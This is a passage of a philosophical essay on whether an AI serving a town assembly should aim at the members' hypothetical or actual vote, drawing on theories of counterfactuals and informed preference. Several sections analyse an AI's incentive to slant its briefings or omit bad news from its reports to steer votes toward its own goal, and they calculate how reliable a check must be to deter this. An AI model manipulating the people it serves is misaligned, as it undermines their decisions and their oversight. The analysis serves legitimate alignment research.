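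In another of Enoch's cases, the person is awake and about to cross an unsafe bridge, and a bystander who doesn't share their language holds them back. This may be permissible because the person would agree to it if they knew about the danger. But that justification lasts only until an interpreter arrives. If the person then understands the risk and still wants to cross, the bystander needs another reason to stop them.

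Similarly, an AI might be justified in closing a floodgate at night because the members would want it closed, but that reasoning would not justify spending years building a barrier while they voted against it every spring.

Keren points to two further differences. A patient whose doctors follow their unwise wishes bears the consequences themselves, whereas a government that follows the unwise wishes of a hypothetical majority makes some people bear the consequences of other people's values. A person's right to run their own life does not include a right to run other people's lives. Actual majorities burden others too, but Keren argues that if a community has a right to govern itself, it exercises that right by actually deciding.

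The other difference is that a majority's decision may not follow from the majority's own beliefs. Suppose three members answer three questions:

| Member | Will the barrier fail within ten years? | If so, should the town pay grants? | Should the town pay grants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but majorities accept both reasons for paying grants while a majority rejects the grants. Someone deciding on the group's behalf would have to choose between following its reasons and following its conclusion. A surrogate for one consistent patient never faces this choice. An actual vote can produce the same conflict, but by voting the members have at least committed themselves to an answer.

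### The cost of insisting on actual votes

If only actual decisions have authority, the obvious alternative is for the AI to carry out what the members decide. That would again let it gain 2.4 points by slanting its briefing.

The right to repeal decisions gives the AI more opportunities to influence the members. Suppose they choose grants and can reconsider after a year, and only their final decision sets the AI's goal. The AI could then gain up to 4 points by discouraging them from switching to the barrier, perhaps by leaving bad news out of its annual report.

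People who think authority comes from fair procedures can answer that a vote taken after a slanted briefing was unfair and deserves less respect. This is a good answer, but someone then has to find out whether the slant changed the result, which means asking how the members would have voted after a better briefing. So even people who give hypothetical votes no authority may need them as evidence.

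The members could also vote to give the AI a hypothetical target, so that its authority would come from an actual decision. Lafont's dictator example suggests the vote would not be enough if the members had no say over individual projects. They could keep a veto over each one, which would answer much of the objection. But the AI would then have a strong reason to persuade them to approve whatever its goal was.

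### A goal or a check

A hypothetical vote can serve as the AI's goal, or it can help people check whether something distorted an actual vote. In the second use, the actual vote stands unless the members reopen it. For example, the members might vote for grants after the AI's briefing, while a similar group briefed by independent engineers prefers the barrier. The members would then have good reason to ask what the AI left out, and perhaps to vote again.

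Dworkin's objection applies to the goal if the AI's designers claim that the hypothetical vote justifies overriding people. They might reply that a goal is only a setting in a machine, which nobody has to obey. That reply is fair for an AI that only drafts proposals, but an AI that spends public money or takes land for a barrier needs someone's permission, which the hypothetical vote can't provide. The objection doesn't apply to the check, because evidence can be useful without binding anyone.

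Lafont's objection also applies to the goal but not to the check, which is similar to something she recommends. If an informed sample comes to share a minority's view, the minority can cite this result to challenge the majority. She wants such results to restart public debate rather than end it.

Keren thinks informed opinion can also help experts and the public understand why they disagree. Suppose the engineers favour grants and the residents favour the barrier. If residents who learn the facts switch to grants, ignorance probably explains the original disagreement. If they still want the barrier, the engineers should consider whether the residents have different interests or don't trust the engineers.

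Lazar and Manuali's complaint about participation is a weak objection to the check, because the members still debate and decide. Their complaint about transparency could still apply. If a mismatch automatically cancelled the vote, whoever made the prediction would in effect have a veto. A mismatch should therefore lead to an investigation or a new vote, and the members should make the final decision.

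The informed baseline is also better suited to the check, because an honest briefing should usually bring the actual vote closer to it. Comparing the vote with what the members would have done without the AI would raise a false alarm whenever an honest briefing changed many minds.

Even a good check does not remove the AI's motive to slant its briefing. Suppose the check catches a slanted briefing with probability *q*, and the members then vote again after a neutral one. The AI's expected score from slanting is

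9.2(1 − *q*) + 6.8*q* = 9.2 − 2.4*q*,

which is more than the 6.8 it expects from a neutral briefing unless the check always works. The designers would also have to subtract a penalty when the AI is caught. Assuming the check never raises a false alarm, the penalty would have to exceed 2.4(1 − *q*)/*q*. If the check catches half of all slanted briefings, that is 2.4 points. If it catches only one in five, it is 9.6 points, almost as much as the AI can score for delivering the grants.

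## Whether there is a fact about the vote when the AI is the main source of information

To find out whether a slanted briefing changed a vote, someone has to work out how the members would have voted after a better one. An AI that aims at a hypothetical vote has to work out much the same thing. Both tasks assume that there is a correct answer, which is easy to believe if the AI gave one briefing among many, but harder if the members have spent ten years learning most of what they know about floods from it.

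Alan Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* retells two stories by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In one, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and someone runs off with it before they can look. Tweedledee is certain it landed heads and Tweedledum is certain it landed tails. One of them is right, though they will never know which. In the other, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the two argue about how it would have landed. Here there is little temptation to think that one of them must be right.

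A question is *determinate* if it has one correct answer, whether or not anyone can find it. The result of a coin toss that took place is determinate, but the result of a toss that never happened seems not to be. If the result of a hypothetical vote is determinate, the AI could in principle discover it by learning more about the members. If the vote is instead like the toss that never happened, there may be no result to discover.

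### The nearest possible worlds

Philosophers usually explain counterfactuals in terms of *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could have been. In 1968 Stalnaker proposed that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in the world most similar to ours among those where A holds. David Lewis published a similar account in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains, people who wonder what would have happened if a glass had fallen consider worlds much like ours except that the glass falls, and ignore worlds where a wizard has made it unbreakable.

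To apply this to the assembly, we imagine that the AI says nothing about the flood barrier and everything else stays as close as possible to how it is. The town has the same river and the assembly has the same members. If the barrier wins in the nearest such world, the members would have chosen it.

The hard part is deciding what makes one world nearer than another. In an example from W. V. Quine, someone asks what Julius Caesar would have done if he had been in charge during the Korean War. A person discussing his brutality might answer that he would have used the atom bomb, while a person discussing his weapons might say catapults, because each keeps a different fact about Caesar fixed. Similarly, someone imagining the assembly without its AI could keep the members' present beliefs fixed, or keep their habit of consulting experts fixed and suppose that other experts had taught them something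 else.

Overall resemblance is a poor guide. Kit Fine pointed out in 1975 that if Richard Nixon had pressed a button to launch nuclear missiles, there would presumably have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where the button fails and life goes on resembles ours far more than a world in ruins. Lewis answered in 1979 with a ranking of what matters, starting with the most important:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
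2. Make the region of space and time that exactly matches our world as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of those laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance in particular facts.

The world with the faulty button counts as further away than the world with the war, because it requires an extra small violation of the laws and that violation produces only an approximate resemblance to the actual world.

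By this ranking, the nearest world with a silent AI would match ours exactly until shortly before the debate, when some small fault silences the system. The members would still believe everything the AI had told them in earlier years. That suits a question about one briefing, but removing all of the AI's influence requires imagining a much earlier change.

Lewis's ranking also has counterexamples. Suppose you decline to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. Most people would agree that you would have won if you had bet. That judgment holds fixed how the coin landed, which is the kind of particular fact Lewis thought unimportant. Morreau has used Arrow's theorem, which limits how a group can combine its members' rankings, to argue that every way of combining different kinds of similarity into one overall ranking has problems. So defining a hypothetical vote by overall similarity may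 raise a version of the problem that Arrow's theorem raises for actual votes.

### Ties between worlds

Sometimes no single possible world is nearest to the actual one. Of the composers Georges Bizet and Giuseppe Verdi, Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would both have been French or both Italian? Nothing seems to favour either answer.

Stalnaker's original account assumes that there is always exactly one nearest world, so one of the answers has to be right. Lewis allowed ties. On his account, a counterfactual is true only if its consequent holds in all the nearest worlds, so it is false that both composers would have been French and false that both would have been Italian. Stalnaker later replied that such cases are indeterminate. On his view, the composers would have been either both French or both Italian, because that holds however we break the tie,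 but nothing settles which.

Stalnaker's view preserves *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that for any A and C, either C would be the case if A were, or C would not be the case if A were. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, report that this principle has recently become more popular because strong linguistic evidence appears to support it. For example, if someone denies that you would live if you ate a certain mushroom, you naturally conclude that you would not live if you ate it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*). Another argument is that most people put the chance that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads if tossed at 50 per cent, and the chance that it would have landed tails at 50 per cent. These add up to 100 per cent, so the chance that neither claim is true must be zero.

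This dispute matters less for the assembly than it seems to. Suppose that without a briefing the members would have split 50 to 50, and the chair would have broken the tie by tossing a coin. Lewis would deny both that the assembly would have chosen the barrier and that it would have chosen grants. Stalnaker would accept that it would have chosen one of them but add that nothing settles which. On either view, no fact settles which option an AI should carry out if it is told to follow the assembly's hypothetical choice.

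### Why most counterfactuals might be false

Hájek thinks the trouble extends far beyond ties. His slogan is "chanciness undermines wouldiness". In his view, Tweedledee and Tweedledum are both wrong about the untossed coin. If someone had tossed it, it might have landed tails, so it is false that it would have landed heads. By the same reasoning, it is false that it would have landed tails.

He argues that a high chance of an outcome isn't enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. If a 0.999999 chance of heads were enough, then in 100 million tosses of a coin with that chance, each toss would land heads, so all of them would. But the chance of that is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. At least one tails is almost certain, so by the same standard at least one toss would land tails, which contradicts the first conclusion. Any higher threshold below 1 leads to the same contradiction with enough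 tosses.

According to quantum mechanics, almost any everyday event has a tiny chance of not happening. If you jumped, there would be a tiny chance that you would not come down. Hájek concludes that "if you jumped, you would come down" is strictly false, as are most other counterfactuals people use, although he thinks it is still reasonable to say them.

Philosophers have resisted this in several ways. Karen Lewis argues that ordinary conversations leave out such far-fetched possibilities, so the statements people make in them can be true. Leitgeb accepts that a very high chance is enough, but must then give up the rule for combining the results of the separate tosses. Stefánsson proposes that there are basic facts about how untossed coins would have landed. Hájek finds such facts mysterious, because nothing else in the world explains them.

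The assembly has a problem whoever wins this argument. A few undecided members could be enough to create a 31 per cent chance that the vote would have gone the other way, and that chance is too large to ignore, even if people can reasonably ignore the chance that a member will pass through the floor during the debate.

Even when each result is very likely, an AI that handles enough of them will probably make mistakes. Suppose it acts on its predictions of 500 hypothetical votes, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of going the way it predicts. It should expect about five mistakes, though it would expect none if it treated every prediction as a fact. The chance that it makes no mistakes is below 1 per cent.

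Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, proposes replacing similarity with chance. We go back to a *fork time*, a moment shortly before A when things could still have gone either way, and ask how likely C was at that moment, given A. In symbols,

*ch*ₜ(C | A) = *p*,

where *ch*ₜ is the chance at the fork time *t*. If *p* is 1, C would have happened. If *p* is less than 1, we can say only that C would have had probability *p*. In this sense it is true that an untossed fair coin would have had a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and it could be true that the barrier would have had a 69 per cent chance of winning.

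### Four ways to remove an AI

To find such a probability, we need to know when the hypothetical world splits from ours and what happens in it instead. "Without the AI" could mean at least four things. The details and numbers below are invented.

- **Silent in this debate.** The members get no briefing on the barrier but remember everything the AI has told them before.
- **Off for a year.** They also miss 12 monthly reports in which the AI described the barrier's rising cost, so more of them support it.
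- **Never built.** The assembly keeps the research staff it dismissed when it bought the AI. These researchers doubt the barrier's design and persuade some members to oppose it.
- **Replaced by a rival's AI.** Another company's system briefs the members, and its forecasts make relocation look cheaper.

The barrier needs at least 51 of the 100 votes. Suppose that under each baseline the number of votes for it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, so that about two-thirds of the time it falls within three votes of the expected number. If *m* is the expected number, the probability of a majority is roughly

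Φ((*m* − 50.5) / 3),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and 50.5 is halfway between a tie and a win.

| Baseline | Expected votes for the barrier | Probability of a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Silent in this debate | 52 | 0.69 |
| Off for a year | 58 | 0.99 |
| Never built | 47 | 0.12 |
| Replaced by a rival's AI | 41 | below 0.01 |

Each of these probabilities could be a fact about what would have happened under its baseline, but the instruction to do what the members would have chosen without the AI doesn't determine which baseline to use. With the earlier scores of 6 for the barrier and 10 for grants, the AI builds the barrier only if it is more than 62.5 per cent sure that the members would have chosen it. So it would build the barrier under the "silent" and "off for a year" baselines, and pay out grants under the other two.

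The rival's AI is a plausible baseline because an assembly that wanted an AI and couldn't have this one might well have bought another. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Anthropic's Claude models changed people's views the most and xAI's Grok the least. So the result of the hypothetical vote could depend on which rival the assembly would have picked.

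Hájek gives an example of how a vague supposition can undermine a definite conclusion. Suppose we were in a great ancient city on a river whose name begins with "Ti". We might be in Rome, on the Tiber, or in Baghdad, on the Tigris. Most people he asked thought it false that we would be in Italy, even though a trip to Rome is easier to imagine. Similarly, the barrier would probably have won if the AI had been silent for one debate, but that doesn't show that it would have won without the AI.

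Learning more about the members wouldn't settle how they would have voted without the AI's influence, and could widen the gap between the baselines. If better information reduced the standard deviation from 3 to 1, the probability of a majority would rise from 0.69 to 0.93 under the baseline where the AI is silent, and fall from 0.12 to below 0.001 under the one where nobody built it.

### When the AI supplies the options and the question

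The table assumes that the members would have voted on the barrier and the grants under every baseline. This is reasonable if the AI supplies only some of the arguments, but if it is the assembly's main source of information, it may also determine what the assembly votes on.

Members' beliefs are the easiest part to deal with. If the AI told them how often the river floods, then without the AI they would have formed their belief about flooding from newspapers, neighbours or their own experience. How they would have voted then depends on which source takes the AI's place.

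Options that the AI supplies are a harder case. Suppose the AI came up with the relocation grants while looking for cheaper ways to protect the town. Without the AI, the members might have voted between a barrier and doing nothing. A win for the barrier in that vote wouldn't show that they preferred it to grants, because grants wouldn't have been on the ballot. To learn which they preferred, we would have to imagine that somebody else had thought of the grants, and the result could depend on whether that person was a popular mayor or a property developer.

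The AI may be the only reason a vote takes place. Perhaps its forecast of a severe flood put the subject on the agenda, and the assembly would otherwise have discussed parking. In that case the members would have chosen neither the barrier nor grants without the AI, and knowing more about them would not change this. Armstrong and colleagues' formula would still need a rule for the histories in which no vote takes place. The designers could have the AI do nothing in those cases, but that goal would be their own choice, since the members would have made no decision for the AI to carry out.

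### A baseline that moves further away

The table gives every baseline the same standard deviation, which is too small for the baseline where nobody built the AI. That world diverged from ours years ago, and elections, storms and chance meetings could all have gone differently since then.

Suppose the AI is *n* years old and each year adds an independent random shift to the hypothetical vote, with a standard deviation of 2 votes. Since the variances of independent shifts add up, the standard deviation of the vote is

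√(9 + 4*n*),

which is 5 votes after four years and 7 after ten. If the expected number of votes for the barrier stays at 47, the probability of a majority rises from 0.12 to 0.24 after four years and 0.31 after ten. The barrier has not become any more popular on average. The result is just getting closer to a coin toss, and after enough elections the hypothetical assembly might have few members in common with the real one.

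A baseline where the AI is silent only in the current debate avoids this, because the hypothetical world always splits from ours just before the vote. However, it keeps all of the AI's earlier influence. In spring the AI could write reports that affect how the members would vote in autumn even if it said nothing more. If these reports lowered the expected number of votes for the barrier from 52 to 46, the probability of a majority for it would fall from 0.69 to 0.07. Assuming the AI can find out how the hypothetical vote would have gone, its expected score would rise from about 7.2 to 9.7. The no-AI target was supposed to remove the incentive to steer the vote, but with this baseline the AI still has an incentive to do so before the debate starts.

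Armstrong and colleagues' formula prevents this because its baseline policy applies from the AI's first action, so no report the AI actually writes can affect the result. But the hypothetical world then differs more from ours each year the AI runs. Designers therefore have to choose between a recent baseline that the AI has already influenced and an older one whose result depends increasingly on chance. Restarting the baseline after each election would be a compromise, but it would let the AI's influence in one term affect its goals in the next.

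### Preferences that form through interaction

There is a more general reason to doubt that removing the AI would reveal what the members really want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran argue that people don't have a fixed set of preferences to discover. Preferences have several layers, from immediate wants and practical goals to identities and values. They change over time and form partly through interaction with other people, institutions and technologies.

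Kanwal and Tran draw on extensive research in psychology and economics. People are more favourable to a medical treatment when they are told how many patients survive than when they are told how many die, although the odds are identical. Their stated preferences also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After making a choice, people often come to value the option they picked more highly, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they want influences what they want, and that an AI built to satisfy preferences helps create them. They doubt that AI systems can be prevented from influencing people, and want to govern that influence instead.

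They also cite an experiment in which some people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections. These people became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being, but they also consumed less news. The experiment therefore didn't show what they would have thought without Facebook if they had stayed as well informed. An assembly that switched off its main source of information might have the same problem.

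This is a strong argument against the idea of an uninfluenced preference, but it doesn't show that there are no facts about hypothetical votes. A child's accent depends on the people around them, so there is no answer to what accent a child would have had growing up among nobody, but there is a fairly definite answer for the same child growing up in Glasgow. Likewise, there may be a fact about how the members would have voted after reading a particular engineers' report, even if there is none about how they would have voted without any outside influence.

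The argument does count against treating "no AI" as a natural state that people return to. Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories assumes, for simplicity, that Bob goes back to his natural preferences whenever the AI does nothing. An assembly that has used an AI for ten years has no such state to return to.

### How much people rely on AI, and how far it moves them

How much the baselines differ in practice depends on how much people rely on AI and how much it changes their minds. If removing the AI's influence would change one vote in a hundred, the choice of baseline will rarely matter.

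Widespread use of chatbots is weak evidence that people depend on them for political information. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, writes that millions of people in France consult one every day for work, daily organisation or even their private lives. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax policy may also read newspapers and argue with relatives, so neither figure measures how many people get most of their political information from AI.

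The measured effects of AI persuasion vary widely with the setting. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Talking with an AI raised agreement by 12.9 points compared with a chat about a nonpolitical topic, which was 4.6 points more than champion debaters achieved. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more.

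Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The researchers think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

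Other writers also doubt that laboratory results carry over. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people but thinks turning this into real-world influence may be harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies.

This is reassuring about casual use of chatbots but less so about the assembly. The AI briefs its members on the subject before they vote, so they can't easily avoid it, and their situation is more like the open conversation. A small effect can also matter in a close vote. If covert persuasion reduced the barrier's expected votes from 52 to 51, its probability of winning would fall from 0.69 to 0.57.

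None of these experiments measured what happens when one system supplies most of a group's information for years and also drafts its options. The participants still had other sources, and the researchers chose the issues. The results suggest that most people's views today would be similar under several ways of removing AI, but they can't show the same for an assembly that had dismissed its research staff.

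### Using a probability as the target

A defender of hypothetical targets can accept that there is often no definite answer about how the vote would go, and give the AI a probability instead. Armstrong and colleagues' formula already allows this. If a barrier had a 69 per cent chance of winning, it would be the correct goal with probability 0.69.

This works well for a single baseline, but it makes one earlier difficulty permanent. When an AI is unsure of its goal, the scores for delivering each option affect which option it picks. Research can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but if members would really have decided at random, no opinion poll can raise the 0.69, so the designers' choice of scores will always matter.

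Probabilities don't help as much with choosing between baselines. If the designers average the four probabilities in the table with equal weights, they get 0.45. If they give half the weight to the baseline where the AI is silent in this debate and divide the rest equally, they get 0.53. An AI that scored 10 for correctly delivering either option would pay out grants in the first case and build the barrier in the second. The chance that a member would have changed sides is a fact about the world, but there is no similar fact about how much weight "never built" deserves.

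### Specifying the baseline exactly

Designers can avoid averaging by stating exactly what they mean by "without the AI's influence." One way is to use Everitt and colleagues' idea of a safe policy, such as having the AI read out the engineers' report and then say nothing more.

A theory of counterfactuals common in computer science makes such specifications precise. Researchers write down a set of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on others. For the assembly, *B* could stand for what the AI tells the members, *K* for what they believe about the barrier and *V* for how they vote. *K* depends on *B* and on other sources, and *V* depends on *K*. To find out what would have happened with a different briefing, the researchers carry out an *intervention*:

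1. They remove the equation that normally determines *B*.
2. They set *B* to the briefing they want to consider.
3. They use the remaining equations to work out *K* and then *V*.

An intervention avoids having to explain why the AI behaved differently. In Lewis's nearest world, a fault silences the AI, and some members might react to the fault by losing confidence in engineering projects such as barriers. An intervention changes the briefing without creating a fault for the members to react to.

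The equations still have to be right, however, and they describe what the members would believe under different conditions. Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem in 1947. A match would have lit if someone had struck it, but only if it was dry, there was enough oxygen and many other conditions held. It is hard to say which conditions to keep fixed without relying on other counterfactuals. The assembly sometimes meets without a briefing, so it may have experience relevant to a debate in which the AI says nothing. But to predict the vote if nobody had built the AI, the designers would have to decide how the assembly's staff, elections and other sources would have developed, and each decision could change the predicted vote.

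An exact specification can therefore give the AI a definite target, but it can't show that the target counts as what the members would have decided without the AI. Whether the designers should have picked a different baseline is a further question about values.

### Acting only where the baselines agree

Some questions have the same answer however we remove the AI. Suppose the assembly also votes on repairing the town's broken flood sirens, and the expected number of votes in favour is between 88 and 95 under all four baselines. With a standard deviation of 3, a majority is practically certain under each one. We therefore don't need to settle what "without the AI" means to conclude that the members would have voted to repair the sirens.

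This resembles Stalnaker's treatment of ties, where a claim is true if it holds however we break the tie. It also fits Kanwal and Tran's account, in which people's broad values tend to outlast their practical goals. Members who want the town to be safe would probably want that whichever system briefed them, even if they disagreed about barriers.

Designers could turn this into a rule that the AI acts on a hypothetical vote only if one option had at least a 95 per cent chance of winning under every baseline on a list. The AI would then repair the sirens but leave the choice between the barrier and grants to the actual vote. The result depends on which baselines are on the list, since adding another rival's AI could mean that they no longer agree. The rule would also be least useful where the AI has the most influence, because the baselines are most likely to disagree there. Carroll and colleagues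 found a similar limit for individuals, since there may be no policy that is best according to all the preferences an AI could give someone.

### A fact, a range or nothing

A hypothetical vote can still be meaningful when the members relied on an AI for information. Suppose the AI was their main source on the barrier, but the designers have specified what briefing would have replaced it. Suppose also that the hypothetical world splits from ours only a few days before the vote, and that the same members would have faced the same motion. There is then a fact about how likely the barrier was to win. If the chance is close to 0 or 1, the AI can treat it as an answer for most purposes, even if Hájek is right that saying how the vote "would" have gone is strictly too strong. If the chance is 0.69, the most anyone can truthfully say is that the barrier was more likely to win than not.

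If the designers specify only that the AI should have no influence, they can get a range at best. For the sirens, the range is so narrow that it works as well as a single answer. For the barrier, it runs from below 0.01 to 0.99, which rules out almost nothing. The range tends to widen when the assembly has relied on the AI for many years, because the assembly could have filled the gap in more ways.

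If a group would not have faced the same decision without the AI, there is no fact about how it would have voted. This happens when the members would never have voted on flood defences, or when nobody else would have thought of one of the options. An AI could still invent a vote and calculate a number, but the number would depend on details its designers had made up.

An assembly can influence which of these situations it ends up in. If it keeps its own research staff, lets members propose their own options and holds some debates without the AI, its members still know how to vote without the AI.

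## Whether choosing the hypothetical situation chooses the values

Of the four ways of removing the AI, two led it to build the barrier and two led it to pay grants. Someone who prefers grants therefore has a reason to argue that "without the AI" means "if nobody had built it", and can do so without mentioning grants. Critics suspect that the choice of hypothetical generally depends on the chooser's values in this way. If they are right, designers who say they are only carrying out what people would want are also acting on some of their own values.

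### Who informed the public before

The no-AI baseline removes the AI's influence on what people think but keeps every other influence, so it is less neutral than it looks. Suppose the local newspaper belongs to a firm that hopes to build the barrier, and its coverage adds five votes in favour. If the AI stays silent, the expected number of votes for the barrier is 52, which gives it a 69 per cent chance of winning. If the newspaper had also stayed silent, the expected number would be 47 and the chance 12 per cent. The baseline stops the AI from using its own influence to pick its goal, but the AI will probably carry out a decision that the newspaper's owner produced.

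The owner does better under this arrangement than in an ordinary vote, where an honest briefing from the AI might correct the newspaper's exaggerations. The no-AI target excludes that correction as AI influence but keeps the exaggerations.

A defender can answer that the AI is a special case because it briefs every member at once and its own goal depends on the result, whereas people know who owns the newspaper and can read another one. This is a sensible reason to exclude the AI's influence and keep the newspaper's. But it depends on a judgement about which influences are dangerous, and people who distrust the newspaper more than the AI will reject that judgement.

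Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody can say an AI influenced someone without answering the question "relative to what?" Their own answer is inaction. A policy π influences a person if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop),

where ξ^θ is the sequence of states of mind the person goes through and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. By this definition, teaching people a difficult concept and manipulating them are both influence. That makes the definition useful for measuring how much an AI changes people, but it gives no reason to think the changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues note that changing people can be the main point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. They also tried an objective that forbids any departure from how people's preferences would have developed without the AI. In most of their examples, the only policy it allowed was to do nothing.

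### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Diana and her AI trainer are an example. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once she has energy she scores them at 100 and −100. Bob's example uses the same numbers.

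Many people would side with Bob as he was before the AI changed him and with Diana as she is afterwards. No rule that looks only at the numbers can do both. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI that might find itself in either case at random. If those two judgements are correct, any general objective will make the AI treat either Bob or Diana wrongly. (They add that nudging Diana may be paternalistic, so even the judgement about her is open to dispute.)

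The assembly could face the same problem. Suppose an AI can get members who favour the barrier to favour grants instead, and that members are content with whichever view they hold. The AI could do this by showing them a genuine inspection report or faked footage of a barrier collapsing, and the scores can be identical in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on what the model leaves out, though they doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. A fuller model could record whether the AI's statements were true. That would distinguish the report from the faked footage, but not a balanced briefing from a slanted one in which every sentence is true. For that, designers would have to add a measure of balance, and people who disagree about flood defences will probably disagree about what a balanced briefing contains.

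### Knowing what every option is like

The informed target does offer a reason to welcome some changes of mind: people choose better when they understand their options. Several philosophers have developed this idea into a *full information account*, on which what is good for someone is whatever they would want for themselves if they fully understood the lives open to them, in imagination as well as in theory. Harsanyi's informed preferences are one version.

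Some critics doubt that anyone could have such an understanding. Sobel argued against it in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and recalls in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that the argument used first kisses as an example. Someone who has already kissed many people can't experience another kiss the way someone who had never kissed anyone would. So nobody can compare all their possible first kisses from experience.

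One way round this would be to imagine a person who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end. A post on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author sets out Sobel's objections:

- Suddenly remembering a life is different from living it, so the person might misjudge the lives they recall.
- The process might drive them insane.
- After experiencing near-perfect lives, they might decide that their ordinary self would be better off dead, just as someone might judge life after a serious brain injury too harshly by comparing it with life before.
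- People's outlooks change over time, so each person would have many idealised versions, and these might give conflicting advice.

A choice about flood defences raises a milder version of the problem. People who have been through a flood, or who have lost a neighbourhood to relocation, may know something about that experience that a briefing can't convey. But a resident who has just been flooded out will probably experience relocation differently from one who has never been flooded. Even in an ordinary deliberative poll, participants who hear from flood victims first may end up with different views from those who hear from relocated families first. The organisers could vary the order between groups, but if the order matters, they will have found two informed opinions and will still have to decide whether to average them.

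The philosopher Connie Rosati asks whether a fully informed version of someone would still be a suitable adviser for that person. Norlin (1995) explains her argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of Rosati's article of the same name. The adviser needs empathy to understand how much blunt criticism hurts the person's friends. But a person without empathy may not care what such an adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

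Rosati also doubts that the adviser is possible. People can choose between peach and liquorice ice cream without changing their tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of refusing to notice them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. Anyone able to appreciate both lives fully would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

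Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, and that the arguments don't affect accounts based on what people would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing. Rosati also objects that full information accounts identify people with their present motives and so can't properly address what kind of person to become. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies by treating a person's ideals as part of those motives.

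In their LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author argue that an AI needs only a good enough estimate of what is good for people, not a definition. It could simulate versions of a person who had developed in different ways and let them vote and bargain in a kind of parliament. No version would have to live every life, and the parliament would settle conflicts between the versions. But someone would have to choose which versions got seats. They concede that if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, a random selection could lead to "a vote by the mad".

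Norlin's point about limited information seems the most useful for the assembly. Members can understand that a barrier will fail within ten years without having lived every possible life. So these objections count heavily against a proposal as ambitious as Yudkowsky's but only slightly against a target that adds a few facts. However, someone has to choose those facts, a decision that full information avoided.

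### Why improve the voters at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch asked why theories that base what is good for people on their desires should improve those desires first. Sobel retells Enoch's comparison with a watch. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time whatever the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, informing voters clearly makes sense if there is a right answer for them to find, but its purpose is less clear if their decision is what makes an option right.

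This makes the informed target harder to justify. If there is a right answer about flood protection, perhaps the AI should look for it directly and treat the hypothetical vote as evidence. If there isn't, the actual vote may be as good as the hypothetical one. Enoch adds that it isn't enough to defend informed desires by saying they lead to more sensible results, because people can devise many procedures that give the results they already want.

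Sobel replies that people who want something because of a mistake about what it is like don't really want it. The members who voted for the barrier wanted one that would protect the town for decades, and no such barrier was on offer. Telling them about the fault makes their preferences apply to the real options without assuming that either option is better.

Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organisers might vary the order of the flavours, have the taster cleanse their palate between them and make sure the taster is equally hungry each time. These steps help the taster find out what each flavour is like, and the organisers can run the test without knowing which flavour is which. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the dispute continues, but Sobel's reply seems right about factual mistakes.

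Designers can justify informing voters about the options without appealing to the result, but they need a separate justification for making voters calmer or more generous. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Brandt's description of ideal observers as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Sobel's argument supports the information and probably the imagination, but not the calm. A resident who is furious that the council ignored the last flood may understand floods better than a calm one.

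Information can also be hard to tell apart from pressure. Suppose a virtual reality headset recreates a flood so realistically that almost everyone who tries it votes for the barrier, including people who had studied the figures and preferred grants. Every detail is accurate. The makers think people finally understand what a flood is like, while critics think ten minutes of terror have stopped them from considering anything else. Asking people who have tried the headset won't settle this, because most will side with the makers, and the headset may have caused that too.

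### A rational self beneath the mistakes

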